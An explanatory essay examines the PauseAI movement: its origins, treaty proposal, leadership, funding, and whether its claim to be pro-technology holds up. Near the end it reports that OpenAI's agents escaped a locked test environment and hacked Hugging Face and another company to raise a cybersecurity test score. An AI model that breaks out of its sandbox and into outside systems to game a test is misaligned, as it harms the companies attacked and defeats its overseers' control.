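# PauseAI: how a movement against frontier AI presents itself as pro-technology and whom it admits

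## What is PauseAI, and what does it want to pause?

PauseAI is an international movement of volunteers, with a small paid staff, that campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. It wants the halt to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Since then its members have protested outside AI companies and government summits, lobbied politicians, and argued for a treaty that would bind every country.

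According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, the organisation opposes only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems, and most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, people who expect new technology in general to make life better. It also admits anyone who wants a pause, including some people who dislike much more of AI than those systems. Whether this open membership is consistent with PauseAI's stated position depends partly on what exactly it wants to stop.

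### Two kinds of worry about AI

"Frontier AI" means the most powerful general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of more powerful ones. A general-purpose system, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as finding tumours in medical images. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier system then, but newer systems have long since surpassed it.

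Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. People worry about this because companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call the alignment problem. If a system pursued other goals and could plan better than its makers, they might be unable to stop it. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. PauseAI cites AI safety researchers' estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome, which range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI warns that both groups may be self-selected, since people who work on safety tend to believe in the danger and people who build AI tend to expect good of it. PauseAI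 does not claim that GPT-4 or its contemporaries could kill everyone. It fears that some later system could, though it does not claim to know which one.

Present harms are the damage people attribute to AI already in use, such as lost jobs, the copying of artists' work, deepfakes and the energy data centres consume. Campaigners concerned mainly with these harms, and with the power of the companies behind them, are usually called AI ethics activists.

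The two groups have often distrusted each other. In *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer, a news publication that covers AI, writes that movements against AI often fall into these two camps. Ethics activists have long suspected that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and that it suits the companies because it makes their products sound all-powerful. PauseAI answers the second charge by noting that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no AI products to sell, were warning of extinction from the early 2000s, whereas OpenAI, by PauseAI's reckoning, first mentioned the danger in May 2023. (Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written about it on his blog in 2015, before he founded the company.) The dates are good evidence that the companies did not invent the idea, but they don't show whether the companies later found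 it useful.

People who fear extinction from AI can also be suspicious of campaigns about copyright or deepfakes, because those campaigns could succeed without reducing that risk. For example, a company could pay every artist whose work it uses and still train a system that nobody can control.

### From an open letter to a movement

In March 2023, a week after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter made "pause" a familiar word in AI politics. Its reasons included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

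Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and others called the letter sensationalist and said it focused on science fiction rather than existing problems. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, and he wanted a pause with no end date. The laboratories continued to train their models.

Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). That spring he put his job as head of a software firm on hold and started PauseAI, which was at first little more than a Discord server. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which PauseAI dates to 23 May 2023. The FAQ also mentions a first protest "at OpenAI's doorstep", announced on 5 May. Only a handful of people came to Brussels, where they demanded an international summit on AI. When the British government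 held one at Bletchley Park that November, PauseAI protested outside it. By May 2024 it could coordinate protests in thirteen countries.

The letter asked laboratories to pause for six months, whereas PauseAI asks governments for a pause that lasts until a condition is met. The reasoning is that a company that stops by itself loses its lead to a rival, and that six months may pass without anyone learning how to make the systems safe.

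### The treaty, step by step

PauseAI (2025) sets out the demand in a proposal that it revises from time to time. In the February 2025 version, it argues that individual countries can and should pause immediately, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But it says the pause has to become global, because governments and companies will not give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue.

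That requires a treaty. Ordinary treaties take years, and a single country can often block them. PauseAI therefore wants a new, fast treaty process that no single country can veto and that includes both the United States and China. It does not describe a procedure that would meet these requirements, and they are hard to reconcile, because a country whose participation is essential can block the treaty by refusing to join.

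The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need its approval at two points.

- **Before training.** The agency would have to approve any new training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a model. For powerful general systems it adds a much stiffer condition: governments should allow the training only if somebody can guarantee that the system will be safe.
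- **Before deployment.** Independent testers would try to provoke dangerous behaviour from the finished model, a practice known as red-teaming. The agency would permit its release only in the absence of dangerous capabilities. PauseAI notes that nobody should rely on such tests alone.

PauseAI counts a system as a powerful general one if it has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train, or is expected by its developers to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of academic subjects. PauseAI says it is not targeting narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

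One billion parameters is a thousandth of the first criterion, so developers would need approval for models far below the frontier. The exam score is also outdated, because GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023 and many small, cheap models now do better. Read literally, the strictest rule would now cover many general systems that nobody regards as frontier AI.

Inspectors could catch secret training runs by tracking the specialised chips that training requires, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and chip factories, and offering rewards to whistleblowers. PauseAI considers this feasible because the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised.

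PauseAI also holds that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, is too powerful for one company or country to control, even if it works exactly as its makers intend. Another version of the proposal would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system and object to the instructions or values its developers had given it.

Several of the remaining measures go beyond frontier AI. PauseAI would ban training AI on copyrighted material, partly for the sake of copyright and equality and partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. It would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. Because training gets cheaper every year, it also asks governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and, eventually, limiting advances in computer hardware, including quantum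 computing. It proposes both as long-term policies, for a time when somebody could train a superintelligence on a home computer.

### How the wording has moved

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) still used the open letter's threshold and asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Four months later, it asked for a "temporary" pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and measured capability by the exam score instead of by comparison with GPT-4. The veto-proof procedure had also replaced an earlier requirement that all member states of the United Nations sign the treaty.

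Under PauseAI's proposal, the pause is temporary only if alignment research succeeds. In both versions, PauseAI allows that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that in that case governments should never permit the training. In the charter it adopted in March 2026, PauseAI Global (2026) says the pause would last until binding international safety standards are in place, and denies that it wants AI development to stop for good. That condition is easier to meet than the proposal's, because governments could agree on standards well before anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence was safe.

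In its proposal, PauseAI urged the United States to go first. By mid-2026, its leaders were saying that they ask for a binding international treaty and never for a unilateral pause, partly to avoid the objection that the West would stop and China would win. They also described the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and said they would replace it if a better one turned up.

### Who runs it

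Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people ran PauseAI, with different members attending each meeting. An executive team of paid staff now makes the decisions. PauseAI lists three members: Maxime Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer who built up the French group, as chief executive; Irina Tavera as organising director; and Jonathan Moody as communications director. Meindertsma chairs a board that approves strategy and the annual budget but stays out of daily operations. A council of experienced volunteers gives advice.

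PauseAI is a federation of local groups and national chapters around a central organisation, which calls itself PauseAI Global. Informal local groups can start in any city. National chapters, such as those in Germany, France, Nigeria and Australia, have more duties and receive more support. The groups and chapters share a mission, values and a message, but otherwise run their own campaigns.

Two national organisations matter most for the disputes over allies and slogans. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher and Oxford doctoral student, directs PauseAI UK. Holly Elmore, a former animal-welfare activist, founded and leads PauseAI US. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls these the most prominent local groups and notes that Elmore has grown increasingly critical of the AI safety community from which both leaders came. PauseAI Global lists her among its national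 leaders but describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with different leadership and a different approach. PauseAI US is also legally separate. Elmore (2024) announced in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore* that it had obtained its own charitable status under American tax law. Some sympathisers doubt that the public notices the separation, and argue that each organisation will get the credit and the blame for what the other does as long as they share a name.

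The division is awkward for PauseAI Global. The treaty it wants depends on the United States and China, but PauseAI US runs the American campaign, and in mid-2026 PauseAI Global had no organised presence in Asia. Its members argue that other governments can press the two countries to negotiate, or convene the talks themselves.

### Size and money

In mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders claimed an organised presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. They leave most policy drafting to other organisations and try to supply the voters those organisations lack, in numbers politicians can see. They like to cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Because this strategy depends on numbers, PauseAI always has a reason to welcome people, whatever their grievance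 against AI.

PauseAI's spending is small. It says that everything it had done since 2023, excluding PauseAI US, cost less than $600,000. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to the American group alone. Miller put the cost of PauseAI UK at about £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI Global had paid. Under the federated model, national chapters are to raise their own funds, and Global could support the British group only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK was still active after that date, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a march of hundreds that it organised later in the year.

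PauseAI Global expected to run out of money in October 2026. Soon after its leaders said so publicly, they learned of a donation large enough to fund it until about December, and they planned to rely on volunteers if further donations did not come. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report from early October, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the website Hugging Face in July. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By then the federation covered 17 countries, and Fournes was still its chief executive.

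## How does PauseAI say that it is not against technology?

PauseAI's FAQ includes the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" PauseAI answers that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and that many work in AI development, love gadgets and have been excited about what AI could do for humanity. For that reason, it says, many of them found it very difficult to accept that AI might be an existential risk.

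In the same FAQ, PauseAI says that it doesn't want to ban all AI. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, as would most future models. On its values page, PauseAI says that members may use AI.

These answers contain three claims: that PauseAI's policy is narrow, that its members mostly like technology, and that it accepts the use of AI tools. Each could be true without the others. For example, people who hated computers could still ask for a narrow ban. The evidence is also much better for some of these claims than for others.

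### The policy: only frontier AI

The claim about policy is the easiest to check because PauseAI has published its proposal. The proposal's exemption for narrow AI broadly supports the FAQ answer, but its measures on copyright and computer hardware reach further.

The distinction is older than PauseAI. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its six-month pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. Meindertsma repeated the point on Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Should we pause AI development* (2024). He added that a pause could come too early and prevent useful innovation, since AI systems can be very valuable. He still wanted an immediate pause because he thought the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system was above 1%.

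PauseAI dropped the GPT-4 threshold from its FAQ as well as from its proposal. An early version of the FAQ, which PauseAI wrote while it was waiting for its first large grant, included the threshold. By April 2026 the ban was on "more powerful general AI systems", and the rest of the answer was identical. The old wording would by then have covered the main chatbots that people use at work. The new wording avoids this, but it doesn't specify what the systems must be more powerful than. If this means more powerful than existing systems, the limit rises whenever a company releases a stronger model before governments act.

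Will Petillo, the volunteer who then led PauseAI's work with new members, defended this kind of vagueness on the podcast Into AI Safety (2025), speaking for himself. He said that a limit on training computation could go out of date if companies found better algorithms or got more out of a model after its main training run, so PauseAI had to be flexible about exactly what it wanted to slow down.

Petillo also argued for targeting frontier training because many of the biggest risks come from it and because it is a bottleneck. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which take place in a few locations and depend on hardware from near-monopolies, so a pause requires agreement among relatively few parties. Once a technology has spread, governments have to deal with its misuse in many places. Each training run can produce capabilities that nobody predicted, and people build many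 products on those capabilities, each with its own effects on society. A government that acts at the training stage affects everything that follows.

Petillo accepted that a pause would delay good effects as well as bad ones, but thought it worthwhile because society had not yet adapted to the AI it already had. That argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, and someone who thought technology in general was moving too fast could accept it. His reasoning therefore supports a narrow policy partly because such a policy is practical, and it doesn't imply that AI outside the frontier is harmless.

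The FAQ answer also depends on the word "most", which refers to the number of models, so a junk mail filter counts as much as the successor to the world's strongest chatbot. Most future models could stay legal while governments stopped the ones that are the AI industry's highest priorities. Those models would remain banned until developers could build "provably safe" AI, which Meindertsma explained as AI with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping to create a biological weapon. He told Clearer Thinking that he didn't know how to build such a system or exactly how to define one, and that he wasn't convinced it was possible. The requirement of provable safety is the main difficulty with calling the policy pro-technology.

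### The members: mostly techno-optimists

There appears to be no published survey of PauseAI's members, so the claim that most of them consider themselves techno-optimists rests on PauseAI's own statement. PauseAI has an online form where supporters can tell their stories and optionally give their role or industry. The responses can't show whether the claim is true, because supporters choose whether to fill in the form and PauseAI collects the stories partly for publicity.

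The biographies of several leaders do fit the description. Meindertsma and Fournes both worked in technology before they joined the movement. Meindertsma found AI safety interesting but abstract for about seven years. Around the time of GPT-4's release, he came to believe that the danger could arrive in his lifetime, and he cried every few days for about two months. He compares this to the grief of being diagnosed with a dangerous disease. Petillo worked as a semiconductor engineer and a video-game programmer, and was building a tool to test whether algorithms behave safely before he turned to campaigning. Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). He explains his worry with Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop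 it.

These examples make it believable that people who like technology can want a pause, but they are much weaker evidence about the membership as a whole. On its values page, PauseAI instructs members to "Emphasize that many people in our group have technical backgrounds", so outsiders are especially likely to hear about the engineers. Having a technical background also doesn't make someone optimistic about technology, since an engineer may well expect new technology to make life worse.

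The FAQ's answer about techno-optimists is also old. Its wording is identical in the early version and the version of April 2026, although the organisation changed a great deal in between. When Meindertsma spoke to Clearer Thinking in April 2024, PauseAI's largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people and its Discord server had about 800 members. Many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds, which he described as "something that we're really trying to diversify". If PauseAI has since diversified, the share of engineers must have fallen, and the share of techno-optimists may have fallen too.

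The sentence's continued presence in the FAQ also doesn't show that anyone has checked it recently. In the same version, PauseAI still answers whether GPT-4 will kill us. It also still writes that "just three years ago" people expected AI to pass the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in 2055, and that AI passed it in April 2023.

In mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders appealed for support in a forum post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher who says he has no technical skills, estimated in a comment that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He saw a real danger of PauseAI "simply becoming an anti-AI vehicle". This is one volunteer's estimate, probably based on one country, and someone who joins because of job losses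 or data centres may still love gadgets. But many of these new members don't sound like the person the FAQ describes, a technology enthusiast who reluctantly discovers that AI could kill everyone.

PauseAI doesn't require its local organisations to share the enthusiasm either. Every chapter must adopt the ten statements in PauseAI's *Core Positions*, but none of them concerns the benefits of AI or members' attitude to technology in general. PauseAI does call AI "the most transformational technology of our time" and denies that it is only a speculative bubble. This separates PauseAI from critics who think AI is mostly hype, but a person can believe that AI is powerful and still detest it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which lists Pause AI among its endorsing organisations, is warmer. Its signatories look forward to controllable AI tools that help create "unprecedented health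 and prosperity". The endorsement is some evidence of the organisation's outlook, though it is little evidence of what individual members think.

### Conduct: "Using AI is ok"

One of the values PauseAI lists is "Using AI is ok". It wants to halt frontier development but accepts using AI to help achieve its goals, and it says that AI models already translate its website and help to improve the site technically. PauseAI explains that it does not want "purity spirals about being against AI". In a purity spiral, members of a group compete to show the strictest commitment to its cause, so the standard keeps rising and people who were acceptable a year earlier come under suspicion. In PauseAI, this might begin with criticism of members who use AI to make pictures and end with criticism of anyone who uses a chatbot to correct their spelling.

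In its *Communication Strategy*, PauseAI tells members that they may use AI for research and for developing ideas, but that they should not publish AI-generated content as if it were PauseAI's own. It is especially firm about images and videos. It explains that "even if we are not anti-AI", people could easily call its members hypocrites. This rule is a little hard to reconcile with allowing machine translation of web pages, which also produces AI-generated text. Presumably PauseAI regards a translation as a version of something a person wrote, but a generated picture as the AI's own work.

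PauseAI's written rules are good evidence that it permits the use of AI, and its translated website is an example of that use. Neither shows how many members use AI or how local groups treat those who do. They are also weak evidence that PauseAI is enthusiastic about AI, because it defends AI here only as a help to its campaign, and a group can use a technology without favouring it.

### "Doomer" and "anti-AI"

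Meindertsma rejected the label "doomer" in a May 2024 WIRED article about PauseAI's protests in London and other cities. The word is usually a mocking one for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.

Whether he is a doomer depends on what the word means. Some people use it for anyone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, as he plainly does. But it also suggests certainty or resignation. Someone who was sure of disaster would have little reason to organise a protest, and PauseAI discourages both attitudes. In its communication strategy, PauseAI tells members not to say that AI will take over or that it will reach a given level in a given number of years, because nobody can predict the future. It calls fatalism comfortable, since people who have lost hope don't have to do anything, and asks members to stress that a pause is still possible.

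"Anti-AI" is a more awkward label because Meindertsma once used it himself. He told Clearer Thinking that he had invited a journalist to PauseAI's first protest in Brussels by saying it would probably be "the first anti-AI protest in the world". Seven people came, and Politico published an article about them. The phrase helped explain to a reporter why such a small protest was news.

By late 2025, people in PauseAI were trying to get rid of the label "anti-AI". When Transformer published its guide to the protest groups that November, one commenter objected to the label, asked for a different title and pasted in the FAQ answer about techno-optimists. Another wrote "we are anti-AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) and said that the people who called PauseAI anti-AI were usually lobbyists for big technology companies. Transformer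 then added a note saying that not all the groups in its guide opposed all forms of AI.

"Anti-AGI" describes PauseAI more accurately than "anti-AI", since it leaves out medical software and other narrow systems. But PauseAI's official position would let development resume on certain conditions, whereas someone simply against AGI might refuse it on any terms.

### Whom the description is for

Engineers may assume that PauseAI's members don't understand the technology, or that they dislike it and have found a respectable excuse to oppose it. The FAQ's references to gadget lovers and AI developers address that suspicion. Meindertsma has also argued that accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, should probably support a pause. Many of them hope that everyone will one day have a personal superintelligence, and he thinks a pause would give society time to work out how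 to share that power.

In the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic also complained that many in PauseAI were trying to unite all opponents of work on AI, including "neo-Luddites". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and people now use the name for anyone hostile to new technology. PauseAI's claim that its policy is narrow answers this complaint better than its claim about its members, because PauseAI can hold any ally to the same limited demand, whatever that ally thinks of technology. On its values page, PauseAI welcomes people who worry about different risks, as long as they want the pause.

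PauseAI mainly tries not to look foolish to journalists and politicians. It writes on its values page that people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so members must "be extra careful to not look crazy". It recommends in its communication strategy that members cite surveys of experts, point out that the three most cited AI scientists have all warned of existential risk, and use simple language that still shows they understand the technology. It also gives members precedents for selective bans. Governments have banned CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and laser weapons designed to blind people, and politicians could support either ban without opposing refrigerators or lasers.

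PauseAI's instruction to stress technical backgrounds appears on the same page as its promise to be honest and not sugarcoat its message. The two are compatible if PauseAI has as many engineers as it implies. A short anonymous survey of members' work and attitudes to new technology would show whether it does.

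## Can a group that wants frontier AI halted call itself pro-technology?

Even if a survey showed that most PauseAI members like technology, critics could say that the members' policy contradicts their tastes. The members are asking governments to stop what may be the most important invention of the century, which seems odd for a techno-optimist to want.

PauseAI Global says in its charter, "We are not anti-technology." This is a more cautious claim than the one about techno-optimists in the FAQ, and someone with no general opinion about technology could also make it. It is easier to defend because it requires only that PauseAI's members judge each technology by its likely effects.

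### Judging technologies one at a time

The leaders of PauseAI US, Elmore and organising director De Simone, defended the pro-technology label in an essay for PauseAI's newsletter. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air. Elmore and De Simone argue that the aircraft was new and extremely complex, but passengers mainly want aeroplanes so safe that they never have to think about them. They conclude that progress includes reliability as well as speed, and that a pause can be part of developing a technology properly.

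Pause advocates accuse accelerationists of two mistakes. One is treating all technology as a single thing, which some advocates call a bucket error because it puts separate ideas in the same mental bucket. The usual example is a girl who thinks that being a writer means spelling correctly, so when somebody points out a misspelt word, she bursts into tears and insists that she can be a writer. Ploughs, computer viruses and glucose monitors for diabetics are all technology, but the success of the plough is almost no evidence about whether a virus will do any good.

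The other mistake is hindsight bias. People look back at the steam engine and the internet, which turned out well, and assume that the next invention will too. They tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which they think of as weapons rather than technology. They also can't look back at an invention that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived it.

Elmore and De Simone agree that technology has done incalculable good. They think superintelligence might be an exception because every earlier tool extended human brains and hands, whereas a superintelligence might have its own goals and be better than people at pursuing them. They compare it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Ice Age Europe, which went badly for the Neanderthals. The comparison explains the fear well, but it assumes that a superintelligence's interests would conflict with ours, which many critics dispute.

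The critics also have a reasonable answer to the charge of lumping technologies together. They can favour new technology by default and change their minds if the evidence is strong enough, just as most people think lying is usually wrong but accept exceptions for strong reasons. Many people worry about each new invention while happily using the last decade's, and pause advocates may share that bias. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can yet test which earlier technologies it resembles, and the whole history of technology may be the best guide available.

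But a techno-optimist can presume that things will go well and still consistently want a pause when the possible loss is enormous. Someone could believe that superintelligence has a 90% chance of curing most diseases and making everyone rich, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. That person expects it to turn out wonderfully but may still want to wait, just as people can refuse to board an aeroplane with a one in ten chance of crashing without being against flying. The position becomes harder to defend as the probability of disaster gets smaller.

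### What has to happen before the pause ends

The comparison with a faulty aeroplane works only if the engineers can fix the fault. Elmore and De Simone accept that companies would release no new frontier models during a pause, but they expect the pause to be full of research, learning and social innovation. Researchers could study existing models, and firms could keep developing narrow systems.

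However, Elmore and De Simone don't think that solving the alignment problem would be enough reason to resume. They imagine a superintelligence that does what people want and makes better decisions than humans do. People start to consult it about laws and plans for the future, and gradually let it decide everything important. They might be happy, but they would have become a domesticated species. Elmore and De Simone offer this story as one of many ways safe AI could still produce a bad future.

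They therefore list other conditions that might have to come first, including trustworthy national and global institutions, plans for handling mass job loss, and safeguards against control by huge companies or nationalist governments. The world might also have to consent, for example in a global referendum. People in general might need to think more deeply about the future and extend moral concern to later generations.

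Some of these are ordinary demands on a dangerous industry. The last one has no obvious test, and no country has ever met it for any technology. An opponent of superintelligence who wanted to delay it forever could accept the whole list. PauseAI Global's charter requires much less, since binding safety standards would end its pause. The two organisations could thus give different answers on whether the movement is pro-technology, even though the leaders of one wrote the essay and the other published it in its newsletter.

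Elmore and De Simone borrow part of their case from the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe, would think carefully about what it ultimately values. Ord's idea is compatible with great enthusiasm for technology, because its aim is to use technology well over a very long future. But someone who expects new technology to improve life soon will think that waiting gives up a lot.

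### Electricity in 1880

How much a pause would cost depends on what AI would otherwise do for the economy. Pause advocates often say they favour technology and economic growth, with AI as the single exception. Critics reply that this exception may eventually include nearly everything else. They compare pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology, but most of the important inventions of the next century needed it.

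The critics rely on simple models of economic growth. Today, a rich economy can use its profits to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do people's work, the economy could build workers too. The extra output would pay for more AI, some of which would do research that makes the next generation cheaper. Growth might then become ten times faster or more.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an economy produces 100 units a year and would grow at 2% annually without AI or 20% with it. After five years, it would produce about 110 units a year without AI and 249 with it. AI would account for 139 of the 149 units of growth, or about 93%. Someone who supported every technology except AI would be supporting the source of the other 7%.

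This is a serious problem for the claim to be pro-technology, and it gets worse as AI becomes more useful. But pause advocates can dispute each of the several premises that the conclusion requires.

AI has to be able to replace people in almost all work, including physical work. If it could design a house in a second but the owners still waited months for a plumber, the plumber would limit how fast anyone could build houses. Growth might then rise, but stay well below 20%.

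The growth also has to come from the systems that a pause would forbid. Companies have barely begun to apply existing AI to robots, offices and laboratories. If existing AI alone could raise growth to 5%, output in the example would reach 128 during a five-year pause, and the pause would still cost 121 of the 149 units of growth, instead of 139. Critics add that limiting the supply of chips would also slow robotics, because engineers need a lot of computing power to train robots and simulate the places where the robots will work.

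A pause may delay the growth rather than destroy it. Suppose the economy grows at 2% for the five years of the pause and at 20% after that. It reaches 249 about four and a half years later than it would have without the pause. For someone who dies in the meantime of a disease that AI would have cured, the delay is as bad as a permanent ban. For humanity as a whole, it is a much smaller loss than extinction, and even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction might justify it. This argument doesn't apply if the pause never ends, and PauseAI says it should never end if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable. In that case, PauseAI would have to argue that the 20% growth could never have been achieved safely.

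The critics who compare AI with electricity also doubt that AI's danger is unique. They argue that major technologies have always destroyed what some people regarded as the world. Farming must have looked like that to hunter-gatherers, and it did lead to the end of many of their cultures, often violently, but the wider world went on and became richer. These critics think a future full of digital minds could likewise be valuable even if humans were a small part of it, though they hope and expect that the two will live together in peace.

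Electricity is a weak comparison because nobody in 1880 thought it might become smarter than the people using it. The comparison with farming is closer, but it depends on a view of value that few people share. Most techno-optimists like technology because it makes human lives longer and better, and PauseAI's FAQ mentions what AI could do for humanity. People who value technology for that reason can oppose an invention that might replace humanity without giving up any of their reasons for liking other inventions.

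### How much technology the proposal would cover

People who make the electricity argument accept that PauseAI wants to halt only frontier AI. In March 2025, a critic on the forum LessWrong disputed that too, pointing out that PauseAI wanted developers to seek approval for training runs above about one billion parameters and limits on publishing new algorithms. Both measures were in PauseAI's proposal at the time.

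In its April 2026 version, PauseAI kept the limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on advances in computer hardware. It defended the publishing limits by saying that other fields, such as biosecurity, have restricted the publication of dangerous research quite effectively. The one-billion-parameter figure comes from the October 2024 and February 2025 versions.

The February 2025 thresholds are the most detailed, and they can be tested on real systems. Companies usually keep the size of their frontier models secret, so the comparison here includes three older models with published figures alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. PauseAI's rules would apply to new training runs, so each model stands for a future one like it.

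| System | Kind of system | Would it need approval? | Would it fall under the ban on systems without a safety guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Frontier, general | Almost certainly | Yes, since it far exceeds GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | General, 671 billion parameters | Yes | Yes, but only because of its exam score of about 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) | General, 8 billion parameters | Yes | No |
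| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Designs proteins, 98 billion parameters | Yes | No, if it counts as narrow |

GPT-6 Astra is the kind of model PauseAI wants to stop. DeepSeek-V3 was impressive when it appeared, but newer systems are far more capable. It has fewer than a trillion parameters and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵, so the ban would apply only because of the outdated exam score. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a good laptop, but under PauseAI's example figure, a university would need permission from an international agency to train a similar model.

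ESM3 is an especially awkward case because PauseAI's approval rule applies to "AI models above a certain size" and makes no exception for narrow systems, even though PauseAI exempts them from the requirement of guaranteed safety. Read literally, the rule would require a company to get approval before training a large model for medical research.

Needing approval is much less severe than a ban, and an agency might approve small models within a day. PauseAI could also set the thresholds low deliberately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and using more than 10²³ operations to train a finished model further. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies these limits partly by the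 strength of current systems and the better algorithms that researchers will probably find before an agreement takes effect. Because of such advances, a limit that looks too strict today may not be strict enough by the time governments enforce it.

That is a good reason for a low threshold, but it also means that a pause would have to cover more technology the longer it lasted. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous system with a tenth of the computing power, inspectors would have to monitor training runs a tenth the size. PauseAI's proposed limits on publication and hardware are meant to prevent this, but they would also be its most obviously anti-technology measures.

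PauseAI gives the Transformer as an example of an algorithm that made training much more efficient. Google researchers published this neural network design in 2017, and nearly all current chatbots use it. PauseAI suggests that governments could suppress papers describing such algorithms by methods like those they use against illegal pornography. But the researchers developed the Transformer for machine translation, and biologists have since used it to model proteins. If a government had kept the paper secret to delay chatbots, it would have delayed those uses too. However, PauseAI treats such limits as a long-term policy.

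The second route to a pause in PauseAI's *Theory of Change* raises a similar difficulty. PauseAI notes that Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If any one of the three stopped, the whole AI industry would stop, so PauseAI suggests lobbying them and the governments with influence over them. However, researchers use the same chips for narrow AI, and manufacturers use ASML's machines to make processors for phones and cars, so a complete shutdown at ASML would halt far more than frontier AI. A refusal to supply only the largest AI data centres would fit PauseAI's stated aim.

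Some critics think any enforceable pause would go too far. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars at Georgia Tech, argues that governments and companies wouldn't let rivals inspect their best hardware and software, and that nobody could force a powerful government to comply. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that a pause that did work would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide. PauseAI hopes to avoid most of this by watching a few chip-makers and very large data centres.

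Whether that is enough depends on where new capabilities come from. In a forum comment, Tan argued that PauseAI's approach dated from a time when companies improved AI mainly by training bigger models. They now get much of the improvement by having a finished model do more computation each time someone uses it. If so, a limit on training would miss part of what PauseAI fears, and governments would also have to supervise how people run models. A policy that began with a few enormous training runs would then affect ordinary use of AI, which PauseAI says it wants to leave alone.

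### The companies ask for a slower pace

For three years, PauseAI's opponents could treat anyone who wanted to slow AI down as hostile to it. This became much harder in the summer of 2026, because the people building frontier AI began to say they wanted to slow it down too.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, the agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least one other company too. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for the new capabilities.

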